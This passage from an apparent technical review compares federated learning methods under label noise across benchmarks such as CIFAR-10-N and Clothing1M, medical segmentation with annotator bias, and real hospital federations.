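In Tam's CIFAR-10 experiments, class skew reduced the trimmed mean's gain over FedAvg. With the noise unchanged, the gain fell from 13.7 to 7.4 points when 30% of the clients had only wrong labels, and from 3.1 points to a small loss under graded noise. That loss is specific to CIFAR-10, since the trimmed mean beat FedAvg by 7 points on MNIST and 3 on Fashion-MNIST under the same combination of graded noise and class skew. Jiang's main experiments also use this combination.

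The gains under graded noise on IID data are somewhat larger than the calculation suggests. One possible reason is that, over ten local epochs per round, the models of noisier clients move farther from the shared model. These larger changes have more influence on a plain average, and a robust rule limits that influence. The same effect might explain why the median beat FedAvg by 2 to 5 points in Jiang's three CIFAR-10 settings with symmetric noise up to 80%.

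The benefit of trimming depends heavily on the number of bad clients. Across three datasets with equal and unequal amounts of IID data, the trimmed mean beat FedAvg in five of six comparisons when each client had a 20% chance of being bad, but lost all six at 40%, by as much as 19 points. At 40%, at least half of the 20 clients would be bad in about a quarter of draws (own calculation), and trimming would then no longer favor the clean ones.

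## Do the results hold for real annotators and institutions?

Most experiments on uneven noise add mistakes to clean labels. A few datasets contain real labelers' mistakes, but their creators collected the labels centrally, and researchers later divided them among simulated clients. Tests on these datasets show how methods perform with realistic mistakes, but provide much less evidence about differences between clients.

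### Real mistakes, divided at random

Jiang et al. and Peng et al. both use the noisiest versions of CIFAR-10-N and CIFAR-100-N, in which crowd workers mislabeled 40.2% of the images. Clothing1M, the set of shop photographs labeled from web text, has 14 classes, and about 39.5% of its labels are wrong.

A random split gives every client almost the same noise rate (own calculation):

| Dataset | Clients | Images per client | Spread of noise rates between clients |
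|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-N or CIFAR-100-N | 100 | 500 | 2.2 points |
| CIFAR-10-N or CIFAR-100-N | 20 | 2,500 | 1.0 points |
| Clothing1M | 500 | 2,000 | 1.1 points |
| Clothing1M | 100 | 10,000 | 0.5 points |
| For comparison: linear ramp, 0 to 80% | 100 | any | 23 points |

Jiang and colleagues split Clothing1M at random into 100 equal parts, so the clients share one pattern of labeling mistakes, apart from chance differences. They call the split non-IID, but a random split of pooled data is IID by construction. The experiment therefore tests real labeling mistakes but hardly tests variation between clients.

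Class skew makes noise rates vary somewhat across clients, because crowd workers find some classes harder than others. If the noise rates of the classes have a standard deviation of 10 points and each client holds five random shards, the clients' noise rates have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points (own calculation). But the same crowd labeled every client's images, and Peng and colleagues write that the noise depends on the annotators rather than the clients.

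### Crowd workers' mistakes did less harm than synthetic ones

In Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, FedAvg scored 24 to 29 points higher with crowd workers' labels than with symmetric noise at rates from 0 to 80%, although the average noise rate is about 40% in both cases. It even scored 4 to 17 points higher with the crowd workers' labels than with synthetic noise at rates from 0 to 40%, where only half as many labels are wrong.

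Uneven noise is not necessarily the cause. Only the synthetic noise rates differ much between clients, but synthetic labels and crowd workers' labels also contain different kinds of mistakes. Crowd workers tend to err on ambiguous images, and a wrong label on an ambiguous image may mislead the model less than one on a clear image.

Peng and colleagues provide a partial check by comparing synthetic and real labels at client noise rates of about 40%. With real labels, FedAvg finished 3.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 10.2 points higher on CIFAR-100. So the kind of mistake can matter a lot even when the rates are similar, although the runs with real labels were also longer.

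### Longer training reverses the ranking of methods

Both studies tested several of the same methods on the same labels with a Dirichlet value of 0.5, but their results differ on which methods help. The figures are F1 scores in percent.

| Method | CIFAR-10-N, Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-10-N, Peng and colleagues | CIFAR-100-N, Jiang and colleagues | CIFAR-100-N, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
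| FedAvg | 73.0 | 68.9 | 55.6 | 49.9 |
| FedProx | 79.2 | 67.1 | 54.4 | 49.1 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 60.4 | 79.3 | 37.0 | 52.8 |
| Co-teaching | 59.7 | 75.2 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| FedRN | 46.7 | 74.2 | 27.4 | 52.5 |
| FedNoRo | 81.4 | 65.2 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| FedELC | 82.3 | 70.0 | 53.0 | 47.8 |

On CIFAR-10-N, symmetric cross-entropy scored 13 points below FedAvg in Jiang's study and 10 points above it in Peng's. The most likely reason is training length. Jiang's clients make about 60 passes over their data, while Peng's make 1,500 (own calculation). Methods that limit memorization have little to prevent in a short run, and they can slow ordinary learning. In Peng's version of symmetric cross-entropy, an untrained network with 100 classes gets only about a fifth of the usual gradient (own calculation). The studies also differ in the number of clients and in how many train per round, so training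 length may not explain the whole reversal.

FedNoRo and FedELC were the only noise-handling methods that ever beat FedAvg on real crowd labels in Jiang's benchmark, and they did so in four of eight settings. On CIFAR-10-N, their advantage grew with class skew:

| Split of CIFAR-10-N | FedAvg | FedProx | FedNoRo | FedELC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | 88.4 | 87.7 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| Dirichlet 1.0 | 83.4 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
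| Dirichlet 0.5 | 73.0 | 79.2 | 81.4 | 82.3 |
| 5 shards per client | 64.1 | 68.8 | 77.1 | 78.1 |

Both methods adjust for class proportions, which probably explains most of their gain. If they mainly removed the effect of wrong labels, they should also help on IID data, where the same 40% of labels are wrong. FedProx, which has no defense against noise, also gained 6 points at a Dirichlet value of 0.5.

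FedSO, Peng and colleagues' method for checking labels with a model that never trained on them, reached an accuracy of 83.5% on CIFAR-10-N and 61.4% on CIFAR-100-N, 4.0 and 2.8 points above the best competitor. But it was worse at detecting real mistakes than synthetic ones. With synthetic noise, the chance that it rated a random correct label as more reliable than a random wrong one was 97.7% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on CIFAR-100. With crowd workers' labels, the chance fell to 94.4% and 88.9%. The workers' confusions recur at many clients, so the model that checks the labels learns some of them.

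### Small differences on Clothing1M

On Clothing1M, all 19 methods that Jiang and colleagues tested scored within 4.5 points of each other. Xu and colleagues tested fewer methods, with 500 clients. The table gives the best test accuracy from each study, in percent.

| Method | Jiang and colleagues, 100 clients | Xu and colleagues, 500 clients |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 69.3 | 70.5 |
| FedProx | 67.6 | 71.4 |
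| DivideMix | 70.1 | 68.8 |
| FedCorr | 69.9 | 72.6 |
| FedNoRo | 70.5 | not tested |
| FedELC | 71.6 | not tested |
| RFL (called RoFL by Xu and colleagues) | 71.8 | 70.4 |

RFL, in which clients share the average representation of each class, came first in one study and just behind FedAvg in the other. FedCorr beat FedAvg by 2.1 points in the study that introduced it and by 0.7 points in the independent benchmark. On CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise at 80% of the clients, it had beaten FedAvg by as much as 18.6 points.

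The test gives noise-handling methods little chance to help. FedCorr looks for clean clients, and a random split produces none. Training is also short in Jiang's version, where five of the 100 clients train in each of 40 rounds, so each client takes part only about twice (own calculation). The network is also already pretrained on other photographs. Even Krum, which keeps a single client's model, finished only 1.9 points behind FedAvg, compared with 12.8 points on IID CIFAR-10-N. With 10,000 images per client and a pretrained network, one client's model is apparently almost as good as the average.

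Results from centralized training suggest that better methods could gain more. Xu and colleagues report that DivideMix reached 74.8% on pooled data but scored 5.9 points lower when they ran it on the separate clients.

### Real brain scans with injected mistakes

Wu and colleagues tested FedNoRo on 67,969 slices of brain scans with five kinds of bleeding, and 25,331 skin photographs with eight diseases. The images and the imbalance between diseases are real, but they simulated the wrong labels and the division of the data among clients. They treated the original labels as correct, so any mistakes in them remain in both the training and the test data.

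Unlike most of the benchmarks above, these experiments include a run without added noise. The table gives balanced accuracy on the brain scans over the last ten rounds. We calculated the average noise rates and the losses per point ourselves, assuming clients of equal size.

| Noisy clients | Noise rate at noisy clients | Average noise rate | FedAvg | Loss per point of noise | FedNoRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
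| None | – | 0% | 68.9% | – | not tested |
| 20% | 30% to 50% | 8% | 65.3% | 0.45 | 70.2% |
| 20% | 50% to 70% | 12% | 64.0% | 0.41 | 69.8% |
| 30% | 30% to 50% | 12% | 62.1% | 0.57 | 69.3% |
| 40% | 30% to 50% | 16% | 60.1% | 0.55 | 70.1% |
| 30% | 50% to 70% | 18% | 60.2% | 0.48 | 68.5% |
| 40% | 50% to 70% | 24% | 56.8% | 0.51 | 68.9% |
| 60% | 30% to 50% | 24% | 56.9% | 0.50 | 67.1% |
| 60% | 50% to 70% | 36% | 50.4% | 0.52 | 63.3% |

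FedAvg lost about half a percentage point of accuracy for each extra percentage point of wrong labels, whether a few clients held them or many did. The total amount of noise therefore predicts the accuracy loss well in this set-up.

With 8% noise, FedNoRo scored higher than FedAvg did with clean labels, which can't be due to noise handling alone. The fairer baseline is FedAvg with logit adjustment, which corrects for class frequency and reached 73.1% on clean labels. At the highest noise level, FedNoRo scored 9.8 points below that baseline, and FedAvg with logit adjustment scored 18.1 points below it. Four other noise-handling methods, including FedCorr, scored below plain FedAvg at all eight noise levels.

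Another concern is that the random split could put slices from one patient in both the training and the test data. Peng and colleagues rebuilt the split so that no patient appears in both. With noise they injected themselves, FedSO's average recall was 49.3% on the new split and 48.0% on the original one, and the strongest competitor's average recall changed by less than a point. Shared patients therefore don't seem to have inflated these scores.

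### Outlines that are too large or too small

Many medical tasks require an outline of a tumor instead of a single label. This is called segmentation, and in effect it labels every pixel as inside or outside the tumor. In *FedA3I*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue that annotators have habits in how they draw these outlines. Front-line clinicians tend to draw them large to avoid missing any of the tumor, while non-experts may mark only the obvious core.

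They simulate these habits on real skin photographs and breast ultrasound images, divided among 50 clients. Each point $k$ on the correct outline moves outward or inward by

$$b_k = c + r_k$$

where $c$ is the annotator's habit and $r_k$ is a random wobble that averages zero along the outline. To keep the outline smooth, the simulation draws shifts for a few evenly spaced points and fits a curve through them. Every client gets its own typical shift, up to 25 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide, and its own amount of wobble. In one setting 80% of the clients tend to draw too small, and in the other 80% tend to draw too large. The ultrasound images come from three real sources, and each client holds images from only one. So some differences between clients' images are real, while all the differences in outlining are injected.

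A model trained on such data should mark a pixel as tumor if more than half of the annotators would, which puts its outline at the annotators' median shift. For skin images with mostly small outlines, that is 7.5 pixels too far in if we ignore the wobble (own calculation).

FedA3I counters this in two steps. After some rounds of FedAvg, each client reports the model's average loss just inside and just outside its outlines. The server uses these losses to sort clients into those that draw larger outlines and those that draw smaller ones, and gives less weight to the clients that deviate most within each group. It then gives both groups equal total weight, so that the group with more clients doesn't dominate. These weights apply mainly to the network's deep layers.

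The results are Dice scores in percent, which measure the overlap between the predicted and the correct area.

| Method | Skin, mostly too small | Skin, mostly too large | Breast, mostly too small | Breast, mostly too large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 63.9 | 75.7 | 65.3 | 68.5 |
| With weights inside each group | 67.5 | 77.3 | 67.9 | 69.3 |
| With equal weight for both groups too (FedA3I) | 72.7 | 78.8 | 69.0 | 74.4 |
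| FedCorr | 61.9 | 74.6 | 67.2 | 68.4 |
| FedNoRo | 66.4 | 74.2 | 59.5 | 66.3 |
| FedAvg with Dice loss added | 73.5 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 67.3 |
| FedA3I with Dice loss added | 75.9 | 77.1 | 75.3 | 76.7 |

FedCorr and FedNoRo, designed for whole-image labels, each beat FedAvg in only one of the four settings. When most outlines were too small, adding a loss that directly rewards overlap improved FedAvg by 7 to 10 points, more than the full FedA3I method did. The added loss didn't help when most outlines were too large.

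Equal weighting works here because the correct outline lies between the two groups. If most hospitals drew correctly and a few drew too large, giving each group half the weight would pull the model away from the correct outline. Wu and colleagues found that the best balance depends on the noise and that a bad choice can make the step fail. The main comparison also has no noise-free run, and in none of the experiments do all clients share the same habit, so the experiments can't show how much harm the differences between annotators do.

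### What working federations have found

Real federations encounter bad labels. In *Federated learning enables big data for rare cancer boundary detection*, Pati, Baid and colleagues (2022) used data from 6,314 patients at institutions around the world to train a model that outlines brain tumors. One site's reference labels were erroneous, and the researchers reported no adverse effect on the shared model. This fits the idea that many clean clients outweigh a bad one. But a single site among dozens usually has little weight in the average, so this case is weak evidence about federations in which many sites make mistakes.

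In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer for cardiac CT*, Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) connected eight German university hospitals that held 8,104 heart scans. Clinicians had marked anatomical points around the aortic valve on only a small fraction of the scans, and not every hospital had marked every kind of point. Nobody could inspect the labels centrally, so the team compared the relative positions of the points across hospitals, which reveals outliers without exposing patients' images.

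Mixed-up label IDs have occurred in practice. If a hospital consistently swaps the IDs of two points, all its labels for those points are wrong in the same way, like pair-flip noise at a rate of 100%. This is very different from the gradual noise rates in most benchmarks, but it is easy to fix once someone finds it.

To measure how much the annotators themselves differ, Tölle and colleagues had every annotator label samples from the same public dataset. When everyone labels the same images, differences in the labels must come from the annotators. Differences between hospitals are harder to attribute. A standard network trained at one hospital placed points with an average error of 3.5 mm on that hospital's scans and 4.3 mm on scans from the others. Different labeling habits could explain the larger error, but so could different patients or scanners.

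*Federated Learning in Endodontics* (2026), a review of federated learning for dental imaging, notes that readers of X-rays can disagree considerably even within one institution. A single transition matrix for a hospital then averages over its readers, just as a matrix shared across hospitals averages over the hospitals. The review recommends common diagnostic criteria, labels from several readers and a procedure for settling disagreements.

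### Disagreement or error?

Disagreement between annotators doesn't show who is wrong. If two hospitals choose between two diagnoses for the same scans and disagree on 18% of them, each could be wrong on 10% independently, or one could be wrong on 18% and the other on none (own calculation). Neither is wrong if they deliberately use different thresholds for the diagnosis. Relabeling would correct mistakes, but where only the thresholds differ, it would impose one hospital's convention on the other. A model averaged across the two hospitals may then suit neither.

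The same uncertainty affects test scores. *Assessing Impact of Data Quality in Early Post-Operative Glioblastoma Segmentation* (2026), a study of brain scans taken soon after tumor surgery, found that model performance fell as annotation quality declined. But raters agreed poorly on which annotations were good, and part of the decline may come from errors in the reference outlines rather than from the model. A good model can therefore score poorly at a hospital that tests it on poor labels.

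The simulated benchmarks here all assume their clients' noise rates, which range from 0 to 80%, or from 30% to 70% at some clients, instead of taking them from measurements at real institutions. Measuring the rates would require a common set of images that every site labels and a panel of experts who agree on the correct labels. With 400 such images, the estimate for a site that mislabels 10% would usually be within 3 percentage points of the true rate. Measuring which classes a site confuses requires more images. With five equally common classes, each class has only 80 of the 400 images, and the estimate for a confusion that occurs 10% of the time could be off by almost 7 points (own calculation).

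A federation could then retrain its model twice, once after correcting labels at its noisiest sites and once after correcting the same number at other sites, and compare how well the two models match the panel's answers.
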